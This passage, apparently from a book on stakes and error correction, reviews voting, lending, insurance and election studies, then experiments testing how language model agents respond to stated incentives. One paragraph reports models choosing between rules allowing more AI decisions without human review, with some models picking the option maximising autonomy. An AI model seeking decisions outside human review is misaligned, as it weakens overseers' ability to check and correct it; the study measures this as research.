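One of the two supportive studies, by Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, used 104 people. Participants could vote for a selfish option, vote for one that was fairer and better for the group as a whole, or abstain. The experimenters drew one ballot at random and carried out that choice for everyone, so each voter knew her exact chance of deciding the outcome. That chance ranged from 9% to 100%. As it fell, a larger share of those who voted chose the fair option, though never a majority.

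Shayo and Harel ran a similar experiment with 360 people. When a vote hardly matters, a selfish voter may stop paying attention and choose the fair option by accident. To detect this, the experiment included a third option that gave the deciding voter the same money but left the others worse off. Among voters with money at stake, 29% chose an equal split when the chance of deciding was 24%, compared with 40% when it was 0.01%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use.

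Kamenica and Egan Brad found no such effect in a larger experiment. Their 459 subjects received unequal sums and chose whether to split them equally. About half the choices favoured an equal split, however likely the vote was to count. Tyran earlier let 220 students vote on giving away about $10 each, and found that they were more likely to approve if they expected others to approve, whatever the cost. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2017), in *Expressive voting and political ideology in a laboratory democracy*, varied the size of the electorate and again reported mixed results.

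The stake may have a clearer effect on whether people vote at all. In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, Duffy and Tavits asked subjects how likely their vote was to be decisive, and used a scoring rule to reward accurate answers. Those who thought the chance was higher were more likely to pay the cost of voting.

We can conclude little from this about whether voters with more at stake would make fewer mistakes. In the experiments on sharing money, participants know exactly what each option pays and to whom, so they have nothing to find out and no pleasant false belief to give up. These experiments test Brennan and Lomasky's explanation of voters' errors, but not Caplan's. Voting when a draw will make one person's ballot decisive may also feel different from voting in an election, where thousands of people share the responsibility. Tyran and Wagner suspect that this could affect how generously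 people vote.

### Losses, learning and time

Mises and his successors wrote mostly about people who stand to lose what they own. Laboratory experiments rarely put subjects in that position, because university ethics committees object to taking money from them, so Camerer and Hogarth say they don't know how earning money differs from losing it. People did lose their own money on TradeSports, but they had chosen to gamble, and nobody assigned traders to the two exchanges at random. Comparing gamblers with hobbyists may miss how a loss affects someone who would rather not take part.

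The roughly 11,000 hobbyists active on NewsFutures are also unusual, because they took part for enjoyment and could leave if they got bored. A care home's buyer has to order bread whether or not it interests him. If play money works because its users already care, it will probably work less well for routine decisions that nobody enjoys, which are the kind of task where payment most often improved performance in the laboratory.

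An experiment that lasts an afternoon also gives people little time to improve their skills. Camerer and Hogarth point out that someone who expects to face a larger stake for years might take a course, ask for advice or practise, so laboratory results may understate the effect of stakes. On the other hand, what people learn from even well-paid experience may not carry over to new conditions. In auctions studied by Kagel and Levin, groups of three bidders gradually learned not to pay too much, but they raised their bids when the number of bidders rose to six. They should have bid even more cautiously, because the winner of a larger auction is more likely to have overestimated the prize.

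Selection needs still more time, decades in the case of the careful and careless firms. The football study lasted 14 weeks. Some of its traders had been building up play money for over two years, but the study didn't track how anyone gained or lost influence. Even with four years of film forecasts, the effect of wealth moving to better traders couldn't be separated from the effect of new traders arriving.

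Football forecasters also get unusually good feedback. They know who won by Sunday night and can use the scoring rule to see how well they did. Findings from football forecasting may therefore not apply to policies that take decades to succeed or fail.

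## Records of markets, courts and elections where stakes and choices came apart

Someone who owns a slice of ten thousand bad mortgages or lives behind a neglected levee may get no quick or clear feedback, unlike a football forecaster. To correct a mistake, the people who bear its consequences have to see the loss, trace it to a choice and be able to act on what they know. In some well-documented cases from lending and company votes, the people who made the choice avoided the loss, and it fell on others who couldn't do these things. In health care, elections and courts, people have suffered real losses from mistakes and still failed to correct them.

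### Lenders who could sell their loans

A bank that makes a mortgage loan and keeps it loses money if the borrower stops paying. Securitisation lets the bank sell the loan. The buyer pools it with thousands of others and sells investors the right to the payments, so the investors bear the loss. In the American subprime market, which served borrowers with weak credit, the share of lending that was pooled this way rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006. Defaults then rose sharply, and many people concluded that lenders had stopped checking borrowers because investors would bear the losses.

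In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) compared borrowers who were nearly identical except in how easily a lender could sell their loans. Comparing all the loans that banks sold with those they kept wouldn't have been enough, because banks may have sold a different kind of loan. They used the FICO score, a standard American credit rating that mostly falls between 500 and 800, and argued that investors preferred loans to people who scored at least 620. Someone with a score of 621 is practically as likely to repay as someone with 619, but a lender who expects to sell the loan to the higher scorer has less reason to find out what the score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's job is secure.

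Their data covered more than a million loans from 2001 to 2006, and they focused on those whose borrowers had given little or no proof of income. Investors had bought about twice as many of these loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above the line defaulted within two years 10–25% more often than those just below it, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. Since the average default rate was about 5%, this meant roughly one extra default for every 100 to 200 loans. Interest rates were about the same on both sides of the line, so investors received no extra return for the added risk.

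For borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets, the researchers found a similar jump in loan sales at a score of 600, but no significant change in defaults. This fits their explanation, because a lender who has proof of a borrower's income has less to discover. It also resembles the pattern in prediction markets, where real money seemed to help mainly when there was something to find out.

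### Another reason for the cutoff

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, pointed out that these data contained only loans that lenders had sold. The number of sold loans might jump at 620 because lenders sold a larger share of their loans, or because they made more. They used records that also included the loans lenders kept. Their main sample was loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy most American mortgages. At 620 the default rate in this sample rose by 3.3 percentage points, from 23.2%, but the share of loans sold fell by 0.6 points. Lenders were evidently taking less care above 620 even though they were no more likely to sell the loan.

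They traced the cutoff to instructions that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave lenders in the 1990s. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers who scored above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Both companies also built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used, even for loans the lenders meant to keep.

A cutoff like this can make sense for a lender that keeps every loan. Suppose a default costs it $50,000, and a $1,000 investigation would identify half of future defaulters. Investigating an applicant pays for itself only if the chance of default is at least 4%, since 0.04 × 0.5 × 50,000 = 1,000. The lender investigates applicants just above 4% and turns away half of the future defaulters, so about 2% of the remaining applicants default. It lends to applicants just under 4% without investigating, and nearly 4% of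 them default. The applicants who looked safer therefore default about twice as often, even though the lender bears every loss.

Keys and colleagues had considered that lenders might use 620 for reasons of their own. In 2002 Georgia made both lenders and buyers of their loans liable for unlimited damages on abusive loans. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools that contained Georgia loans, and demand for those loans fell. New Jersey passed a similar law. Keys and colleagues found that the difference in defaults at 620 shrank while the states enforced the laws strictly and returned after legislators relaxed them. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so they could have affected defaults in other ways. They found no sign that the laws had reduced the share of loans sold.

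In a later study, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig included loans that banks kept. They again found an effect among subprime loans with little documentation, and attributed it partly to how quickly lenders could sell a loan. Bubb and Kaufman object to studying these loans separately because asking for documents is part of checking a borrower, and lenders asked for them less often when the borrower's credit score was above 620. Looking only at poorly documented loans therefore means selecting them by the behaviour that the study is supposed to measure.

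Bubb and Kaufman seem to be right about the cutoff. If lenders had another reason to check less above 620, the jump in defaults there can't measure the effect of selling loans. But this doesn't show that selling them was harmless. Lenders sold 91% of the loans in the main sample, at about the same rate on both sides of the cutoff, so comparing the two sides can't detect carelessness that affected both.

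The same evidence suggests that penalties from loan buyers can partly substitute for a lender's own stake in its loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bore losses on the loans they bought, and they could see which lenders' loans went bad, make those lenders buy loans back, or stop dealing with them. This gave lenders a reason to take care over loans they would soon sell. The penalties didn't always come in time. Fannie Mae cut off the subprime lender New Century only in March 2007, weeks before New Century went bankrupt. Investors with a small slice of a loan pool were in a weaker position because they could see that borrowers were defaulting but not which checks a lender had skipped. In 2010 Congress restored part of the stake by requiring firms to keep 5% of the risk on mortgages they securitised. In the earlier model of effort, however, a 5% share yields only about a tenth of the possible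 gain.

### Votes without any risk

A share in a company normally gives its owner both a vote and a claim on the profits, so the people who vote on a merger also gain or lose from it. In *The New Vote Buying* (2006), Hu and Black described how investors had learned to keep the vote while shedding the gains and losses, a practice they called empty voting. Their main example was Perry Corp, a New York hedge fund manager. The fullest account of what Perry did is a US Securities and Exchange Commission order, *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009), which Perry accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

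In July 2004 the drug maker Mylan agreed to buy another drug company, King, by giving 0.9 of a Mylan share for each King share. Perry, which already owned King shares, bet that the merger would go through. In an example with invented prices, a King share costs $11 and 0.9 of a Mylan share costs $16. Perry buys the King share, borrows 0.9 of a Mylan share and sells it. If the merger happens, the King share becomes 0.9 of a Mylan share, which repays the loan, and Perry keeps the $5 difference however little Mylan is worth by then. If the merger fails, Perry doesn't make this profit and may lose money.

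Mylan's shareholders had to approve the deal, and the investor Carl Icahn began buying shares to oppose it. Perry responded by acquiring 26.6 million Mylan shares, which carried 9.89% of the votes, and arranged to neither gain nor lose from owning them. For 21 million of the shares, two banks agreed to cover any fall in the price and Perry agreed to hand over any rise. It offset the rest by borrowing and selling Mylan shares. The 26.6 million shares were worth about $492 million, or $18.50 each, but Perry's net cost was $5.76 million, or about 22 cents for each share's vote. By November, Perry had a $20.4 million paper loss on King, which a completed merger would have turned into a $21.3 million profit.

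Perry had a stake in one particular outcome of the vote, like the Ohio mayor who collected $12 for each conviction. Hu and Black point out that the more Mylan overpaid for King, the more Perry stood to gain. Mylan's other shareholders would have borne the cost. They couldn't see what was happening because Perry arranged for most of its purchases to take place abroad or after hours, where they wouldn't appear in public trading reports. The SEC fined Perry $150,000 for disclosing its holding nearly two months late, not for voting shares in which it had no economic interest.

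King had to correct its accounts, and the companies abandoned the merger in February 2005, so the votes did not decide the outcome. The case shows that an investor could buy influence cheaply and had a reason to use it against the company's interests, but not that other shareholders lost money as a result. Hu and Black found more than twenty confirmed or rumoured examples of votes being separated from ownership, nearly all of them since 2002. They recommended better disclosure first because nobody knew how common the practice was.

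They also argue that empty voting can do good. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey owned about 1% of British Land, a property company. It borrowed almost 42 million more shares just before the date that determined who could vote, and used over 9% of the votes to support breaking up the company. Some of the institutions that lent the shares didn't know they had. If Laxey understood the company better than they did, the borrowing may have improved the vote. Laxey's own small stake would also have gained if the break-up had made the company more valuable, whereas Perry's large stake gave it a reason to vote against the company's interests.

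### Patients who paid and cut useful care

Insured patients, like lenders who sell their loans, make decisions that someone else pays for. One remedy is to charge patients part of each bill, which the RAND Health Insurance Experiment tested by randomly assigning American families to insurance plans. *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013) reports that the experiment covered more than 5,800 people from about 2,000 households between 1974 and 1981. Some families received free care, and others paid a share of the cost up to a limit. *Cost Sharing for Medical Care Services* (Newhouse, 1984), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the least generous plan, on which families paid 95% of their bills up to a maximum of $1,000. Families with free care spent about 50% more than these families, so having to pay reduced spending by about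 a third.

The financial stake clearly motivated patients, but it didn't make them choose well. *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that they cut highly effective and less effective care in roughly equal proportions. They didn't find cheaper care either; RAND, the research institute that ran the experiment, attributes all of the saving to patients using less care.

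A patient can see what a scan will cost her, but charging her helps only if she also knows what it will do for her health, which she often doesn't. For example, two scans might cost $1,000 each, where one would prevent $5,000 worth of illness and the other would prevent none. The patient can't tell them apart and guesses that each is worth $600 to her. If the scans are free, she has both, and the gain is $3,000 after subtracting their cost to the insurer. If she has to pay $950 for each, she has neither, and there is no gain. If she knew which scan was useful, she would pay for that one alone, and the gain would be $4,000.

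For the average participant, the missed care did no measurable harm. This may be partly because the experiment left out older people, who are more likely to need treatment. Participants who were both poor and sick did worse. According to a *Health Affairs* abstract quoted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, charging these patients left their high blood pressure less well controlled. This raised their annual risk of death by about 10% in relative terms, for example from 2% to 2.2%.

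The main dispute about the experiment is over the people who left it. Families who had to pay for care dropped out more often, and the economist John Nyman argued that some left when they faced a hospital stay. The results would then omit their bills, making the plans that charged patients look cheaper than they were. Newhouse, Brook and colleagues (2008), in *Attrition in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment*, called this implausible, partly because a family facing a hospital stay would have been worse off financially after leaving. Aron-Dine and colleagues took the problem more seriously and thought uneven participation made the size of the effect less certain, but they still concluded that charging patients reduced spending. The dispute is about how much care patients gave up, and does not obviously explain why they would have cut useful and useless care alike.

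### Two years with a price-comparison tool

Patients in the 1970s had little chance of comparing prices, but by the 2010s some could do so with online tools. In *What Does a Deductible Do?*, Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues (2017) studied a large American firm that moved its employees from free care to a high-deductible plan. Each family then paid full price for most care until it had spent several thousand dollars in a year. The employees were mostly well paid and had an online tool for comparing providers' prices.

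Total spending fell by about 12–14%. But even after two years, the researchers found no evidence that employees had learned to look for lower prices. Employees bought less care of nearly every kind, including preventive care that was probably worth having and scans that may have been wasteful.

Employees also responded to what they were charged for care at the time, rather than to what it would add to their costs for the year. Someone who needs $10,000 of treatment every year and has a $3,000 deductible will pay the first $3,000 whatever she does, so skipping a $500 scan in February saves her nothing, ignoring the smaller charges that apply later in the year. Yet employees spent about 42% less while under the deductible than their expected costs over the whole year would justify. Sick employees did this too, although they could expect to pass the deductible, and they had not improved by the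 second year.

The firm moved everyone to the new plan, so the results don't depend on which employees chose it. But this left no one on the old plan for comparison, so the researchers had to estimate what spending would have been without the change. They also had to adjust for some employees rushing to get treatment while it was still free. These problems affect the estimate of total savings more than the finding that people didn't look for cheaper providers.

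Part of the explanation may be that patients often don't choose where they go. Chernew, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Are Health Care Services Shoppable?*, found that Americans who needed a scan of a leg passed an average of six cheaper scanners on the way to the one they used. Their choice of scanner was tied far more closely to which doctor referred them than to how much they would have to pay. These patients had a stake in the price, but their doctors, who had none, made the decision.

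### Relief that voters see and preparation they don't

Voters may not notice the cost of neglected flood defences for years, and they may never learn how much damage well-maintained ones prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results in American counties with federal spending before and after disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, so voters were rewarding presidents for relief when prevention would have been much cheaper.

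The estimate of $15 may be too high. A 2005 study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council, an American advisory body, estimated that federal grants to reduce disaster damage saved about $4 for each dollar spent, which would still make preparation a good investment. The link between relief and votes is also uncertain, because presidents can partly choose where to send aid and may favour places where they expect to gain votes.

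A deeper disagreement is whether the voters were short-sighted. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a model in which rational voters refuse to reward prevention because they can't tell whether a project is needed or merely benefits the politician who proposed it. A family whose house has flooded knows it needs help and can see whether help arrives, but it can't easily judge whether a new levee is too high, too low or in the wrong place. Impatient voters and uninformed voters would vote the same way, but a published engineering report would help only the uninformed ones.

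### Sharks, droughts and refused requests

Voters may also punish a government for losses it didn't cause. In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and holidaymakers deserted the resorts. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimate in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that this lowered President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also estimate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. If they are right, elections remove politicians for bad luck as well as bad government, and in Ferejohn's model this weakens a politician's reason to try.

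Fowler and Hall (2018), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, studied fatal shark attacks across the United States since 1872 and found little evidence that they affected presidential elections. They also showed that the New Jersey result weakened under other reasonable choices about which places to include and how to classify them. Achen and Bartels replied that most fatal attacks, unlike those of 1916, didn't ruin a region's summer trade. This is a fair defence of their general claim, but the shark example still depends on one election in a few counties.

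Bad weather is much more common than shark attacks, so it allows a better test. *Make It Rain?* (Gasper and Reeves, 2011) covers elections for president and state governor from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage, but they responded far more strongly to what officials did about it. If a governor asked for federal aid and the president refused, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. Voters could trace a refusal to the president even though they couldn't have known what caused every part of the damage.

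Punishing a government after a disaster is not always a mistake. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, argue that a disaster can reveal how well a government prepared. Suppose half of all mayors maintain their levees, but voters cannot tell which ones and slightly prefer the mayor they know. In a dry year, every mayor wins re-election. After a flood, voters see which towns are under water and dismiss the mayors who neglected the levees. Mayors therefore lose more often in flood years, even though they did not cause the rain and the voters have judged correctly. The argument works for levees, but a shark attack seems unlikely to reveal anything about a president.

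### A legal rule that never settled

Litigants seem better placed than voters to correct mistakes. They usually know what they have lost, and they pay lawyers to find out who is responsible. Rubin and Priest expected their lawsuits to remove bad rules gradually. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tested the idea on a rule that often arises in construction disputes.

Suppose an architect's faulty drawings delay a building and cost a subcontractor $200,000. The subcontractor has a contract with the builder but not with the architect. Under the economic loss rule, he can't sue the architect for negligence, because the drawings cost him money but didn't injure anyone or damage other property. He has to rely on his contract with the builder. The researchers considered this rule efficient, since firms in the building trade can agree in advance who will bear each risk and set their prices accordingly.

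The study covered 461 decisions by state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005. For roughly the first two decades, the courts increasingly applied the rule. They then began to make exceptions, which differed between states, and the law had still not settled by 2005. The decisions also varied with the type of claim and the relative economic power of the two sides, which is consistent with Hirshleifer's point about who can afford to sue.

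The courts didn't converge on any rule, so doubts about whether the economic loss rule is efficient matter less than they might seem to. A stronger objection is that construction firms can often write contracts that avoid a bad rule, so they may have had too little at stake to keep fighting it. Appeals are also an unusual sample, since parties settle most disputes long before they reach an appeal court.

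However much the litigants had at stake, they wanted to win. A subcontractor who has lost $200,000 will argue for an exception that lets him recover it, whether or not the exception makes the law better. Much of the cost of an unpredictable rule falls on other firms, which pay more for insurance and legal advice. These firms may know why their costs have risen, but they aren't parties to the case that could change the rule.

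### What a larger stake can't fix

A larger financial stake would probably have changed Perry's vote. Perry understood the merger well, and if it had stood to lose enough from a fall in Mylan's value, it would have had a reason to oppose too high a price. The employees with the high deductible already paid for most of their care, at least early in the year. Charging them more would presumably have led them to skip more care, both useful and useless.

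A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a woman notices half of the losses that her bad choices cause, identifies the choice responsible for a fifth of those, and is able to change half of the choices she identifies. She will correct one bad choice in 20 (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05). Doubling the size of each loss doesn't change that rate if these chances stay the same, but identifying the responsible choice twice as often raises it to one in ten. A larger loss might make her look harder for the cause, but two years of high deductibles didn't lead the firm's employees to compare prices.

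The records don't isolate these conditions as well as the calculation does. RAND assigned its insurance plans at random, but nobody randomly varied how clearly voters, litigants or investors could see their losses, and the cases differ in many other ways. The study of refused disaster aid comes closest to showing that it matters whether people can trace a loss to someone's decision, because the same voters reacted weakly to the damage and strongly to a decision they could attribute to someone.

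People who bear the consequences of a choice can get help from a specialist to see those consequences, trace them to their cause and act on them. Fannie Mae could identify a careless lender when a small investor couldn't, and a doctor can tell a patient which scan to skip. But the specialist also needs a reason to do this well. Fannie Mae had one because it lost money on bad loans, while a doctor who sends a patient past six cheaper scanners pays none of the extra cost.

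## Experiments on language models with stated stakes and in simulated markets

A language model agent that books a scan for someone pays none of the extra cost either. Such an agent uses a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, to take actions such as bidding, bargaining or buying. Its owner gives it instructions in a prompt, and can also write there that the agent will gain or lose by its choices. Researchers have tested in several experiments whether such statements make a difference.

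### Writing for a cause the model prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or in another, and fitted a ranking to its answers. Other pairs concerned religions, animal species and government policies. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit them, so the models' answers were at least consistent.

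The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman gave each model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

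If the rankings worked as motives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, and the margin of error (48.7% to 53.6%) includes an even split. The preferred outcome didn't reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

To check that the models could write better and that the judges could tell, Zhou and Ackerman also added a passage to some prompts urging the model to do well because the competition was important. Those texts won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its share of wins to 61.2%. The judges tended to favour longer texts, and the urging made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, so some of the improvement may have come from length. But the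 preferred outcomes didn't reliably change the length of the texts or any other feature Zhou and Ackerman measured.

The prizes in this experiment all went to someone other than the models, so Zhou and Ackerman were testing something like *a* in the earlier model of effort, the weight a chooser gives to the bearer's share. A flat result doesn't necessarily mean that *a* is zero. The models may work equally hard for everyone, as a conscientious translator would for the charities he ranks first and second, and their owners would mostly want that. But the result does mean that an owner can't improve the work by changing who benefits from it.

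The one exception came when winning would fund a cause that Zhou and Ackerman had chosen as harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts for a competition with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. A described consequence can therefore affect a model's work, but in the clearest example, developers had probably already trained the models to avoid helping such causes.

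### Fifty cents for a correct answer

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered the reward to the model itself. They gave models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving a small Sudoku. One prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer and another said there would be no payment, but the models received nothing in either case.

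Each of 23 models attempted each task 20 times under each prompt, for a total of 3,680 answers per prompt. The models got 68.6% right with the promise of a bonus and 68.1% without it. Chance could easily produce this difference of about 18 answers. When Belotti and colleagues also told the models that they were human participants, the score was 68.6% with or without the promised bonus.

People in similar experiments sometimes respond to pay by spending longer on a task, as the accounting subjects in Camerer and Hogarth's review did. Belotti and colleagues argue that a model cannot do this, since every question sets off a fixed computation and the model's effort is always at its maximum.

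The explanation that a model has no effort to vary seems too strong. Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote better when a prompt urged them to, and many recent models can vary how long they reason before they answer. Belotti and colleagues set the reasoning to "high" where they could and capped the length of every response, so their models may have had little room to increase their effort. Some tasks also left no room for improvement, since every model did the additions perfectly. The results are good evidence that a promise of money didn't help on these tasks, but weaker evidence for this explanation.

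Pay might instead make choices more consistent. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this with four older models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two assets whose returns changed from round to round, and a coin toss decided which asset would pay out. A model's choices are inconsistent if it picks one combination of payoffs over another in one round, then picks the other in a later round when both are available. Wang and colleagues scored consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all of a model's choices.

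Wang and colleagues' usual prompt said that one round would determine the model's payoff, and told it to maximise that payoff. When they instead asked for the solutions it liked most, GPT-4o's average score fell by 0.004, and the other three models' scores didn't change substantially either. But GPT-4o had scored 1.000 with the incentive, so its result shows only that it became barely more careless without one.

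### Tokens that stand for computing power

Stated stakes had more effect when there was no correct answer. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble that paid ten tokens on average. As the guaranteed amount rises, a model eventually switches from the gamble to the guaranteed tokens. A model that only compares the averages, and takes the guaranteed tokens when they are equal, will switch between 9 and 10, which the researchers recorded as 9.5. A lower figure means the model is more cautious.

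At first the tokens represented nothing. In later prompts, the final number of tokens determined how many extra processor cores the model would get, or how strongly somebody would steer its future answers towards helpful behaviour. In other versions, another AI system received the cores or was steered, or a person received $10 for each token.

Of the 42 comparisons that met the researchers' checks, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious for every consequence that affected itself or another AI. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to the cores or the steering, but switched 0.67 tokens earlier when a person would receive money. GPT-5.6's behavior never changed, and Qwen3-8B's choices were too erratic to give a valid estimate. Each of the other seven models responded to at least one consequence.

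This is consistent with the results on pay, because a model might already be solving Sudoku as well as it can, but it can easily become more cautious. Camerer and Hogarth found a similar pattern in people.

For some models, whose tokens were at stake mattered more than what the tokens were worth. Kimi K3 switched from a gamble to a certain payment at 9.60 tokens when the tokens were its own and at 7.76 when they belonged to a person, even though the tokens couldn't buy anything. Opus 5 switched at 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a person, and telling it that the person's tokens were worth money made no reliable difference. This looks like the opposite of moral hazard, but the added caution doesn't always help the person. Kimi K3 would accept 8 certain tokens on her behalf in place of a gamble worth 10, so she would do worse by letting it choose if she wanted the highest average.

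It is unclear what in the prompt caused these shifts. In another part of the study, Mikaelson and colleagues added sentences that shouldn't matter, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. These moved Opus 5's switching point by up to 0.9 tokens, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme fifth of the wordings. Some of its apparent response to processor cores may therefore be a response to extra words. The same sentences hardly affected Gemini 3.8 Flash, so its shift of 0.67 tokens is better evidence that the consequence itself mattered.

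A researcher who wants to give a model a stake also has to guess what the model would treat as valuable. One scenario offered a choice between two sets of rules for an AI system. The first would let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, and the second was a gamble that would allow 45 on average. Opus 5 chose the first, explaining that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. When the first option guaranteed 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 compared that with the average of 45 and chose the gamble. These explanations may not reveal what produced the choices, but one model may turn down a prize that another tries to maximise.

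Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models treated any of the consequences as real. The added sentences changed what most models did, so the stakes were motivating in the behavioural sense used here. However, the study measured only how much risk the models took, and it provides no evidence that a stake would make them notice or correct a bad choice sooner.

### The same game in larger numbers

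If a described stake worked like a real one, we might expect a larger stake to work better. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stake size alone with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate with the other or defect. In their version, the players are suspects who each receive a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives no penalty and the other receives 10. Each player does better in a single round by defecting, but two defectors are worse off than two cooperators.

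The researchers multiplied all the penalties by a single factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard theory this shouldn't matter, just as it doesn't matter whether a price is in dollars or cents. Five models played a total of 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages.

Every model's cooperation changed with the scale. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another. The other four models' cooperation rates changed by between 8 and 24 percentage points, and not all in the same direction. The largest changes came when the penalties were fractions or small numbers, and going from ordinary numbers to very large ones had no consistent effect.

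Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and cooperated when they were ordinary numbers. A simple calculation suggests that this does not show a model behaving better when more is at stake, because larger stakes should make a player who dislikes betrayal less cooperative. If she dislikes betraying her partner as much as a penalty of 1, she defects at the original scale, where defecting in a single round saves her 2 or 4, depending on what her partner does. At a hundredth of that scale, defecting saves her only 0.02 or 0.04, so she cooperates.

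The instructions also had an odd effect. Each prompt told the model either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen3 and Grok did so at every scale. The game is set in a police interrogation, so "cooperative" might mean helping the police, but the study can't show whether the models interpreted the word that way.

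Han and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the effect of scale. The story and personality in the prompt stay the same while the numbers change, so their influence relative to the numbers may shift. Models may handle a number like 0.02 differently from 2, partly because small decimals are rarer in this kind of text. Companies also train their models differently, and models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but none of them requires the model to care more about reducing a penalty when the penalty is larger.

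Other studies found that larger stakes affected models in different ways. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the returns on their two assets by 1,000, the consistency score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 0.980 to 0.802. The model may just have had trouble with the larger numbers. Mikaelson and colleagues varied a gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million and found that four recent models became more cautious as the sums grew, as people often do. To avoid risk, Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the average payoff at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. An owner who tests an agent with $1,000 and then gives it her retirement savings may therefore find that it chooses differently, even if nothing else has changed.

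### A promise, a smaller budget and training

In all these experiments, the stake was only stated in words. If a language model agent ordered the bread for the care home discussed earlier, the owner could write in its prompt that it will lose $10 for every complaint. That might change what the agent orders. If it doesn't, the agent is no worse off when the complaints arrive, unless somebody takes the $10 from something it controls.

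The owner could instead cut the agent's budget by $10 for each complaint. That would be a real budget constraint, but here it might hurt the residents more than the agent, since they eat what it buys. She could also replace the agent with one built on a different model.

Training works differently from stating a penalty in a prompt. The developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the scores reflected complaints about bread, later versions of the model would tend to choose better bakeries, even when no prompt mentioned a penalty. Wang and colleagues draw this contrast when they discuss hypothetical pay, suggesting that a model may have no utility function of its own and that its outputs follow from optimisation rules other people imposed during training.

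Training fits the definition of corrective feedback because a bad result changes later choices, and it doesn't require the model to suffer or want anything. But it corrects the model only if the complaint reaches the developer, who must count it as a bad result and retrain the model. Developers usually keep the weights fixed while an agent is at work, so Monday's stale loaf won't affect Tuesday's order unless the agent or its owner keeps a record. Belotti and colleagues' tests were an extreme case because the models answered each question with no memory of the previous one.

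Training can also determine how a model responds to a promise. A developer could score a model on how well it chooses when a prompt describes a loss, and reward it for taking more care. The model might then respond to described stakes much as a worried person responds to real ones. The failure of promised pay in these experiments is therefore a finding about the models tested, and doesn't rule out other programs responding to stakes.

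### A share worth 14

In simulated markets, researchers impose consequences instead of only promising them. An agent that overpays has less money for the rest of the experiment, as a trader would on a play-money exchange. Gode and Sunder's constrained random-bidding programs could not overpay, but language model agents can.

Two studies used nearly the same market, based on an experiment that Vernon Smith and others first ran with people in the 1980s. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In every period, a share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, so the average payment is 0.7. Cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

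The fundamental value of a share, its worth computed from its known future payments, is

0.7 / 0.05 = 14

because 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 in a period. A trader who holds 14 in cash for one more period ends up with 14.7. If he holds a share instead, he gets 0.7 on average and can still sell it for 14. The same reasoning works in the period before, and so on back to the start, so the value is 14 throughout.

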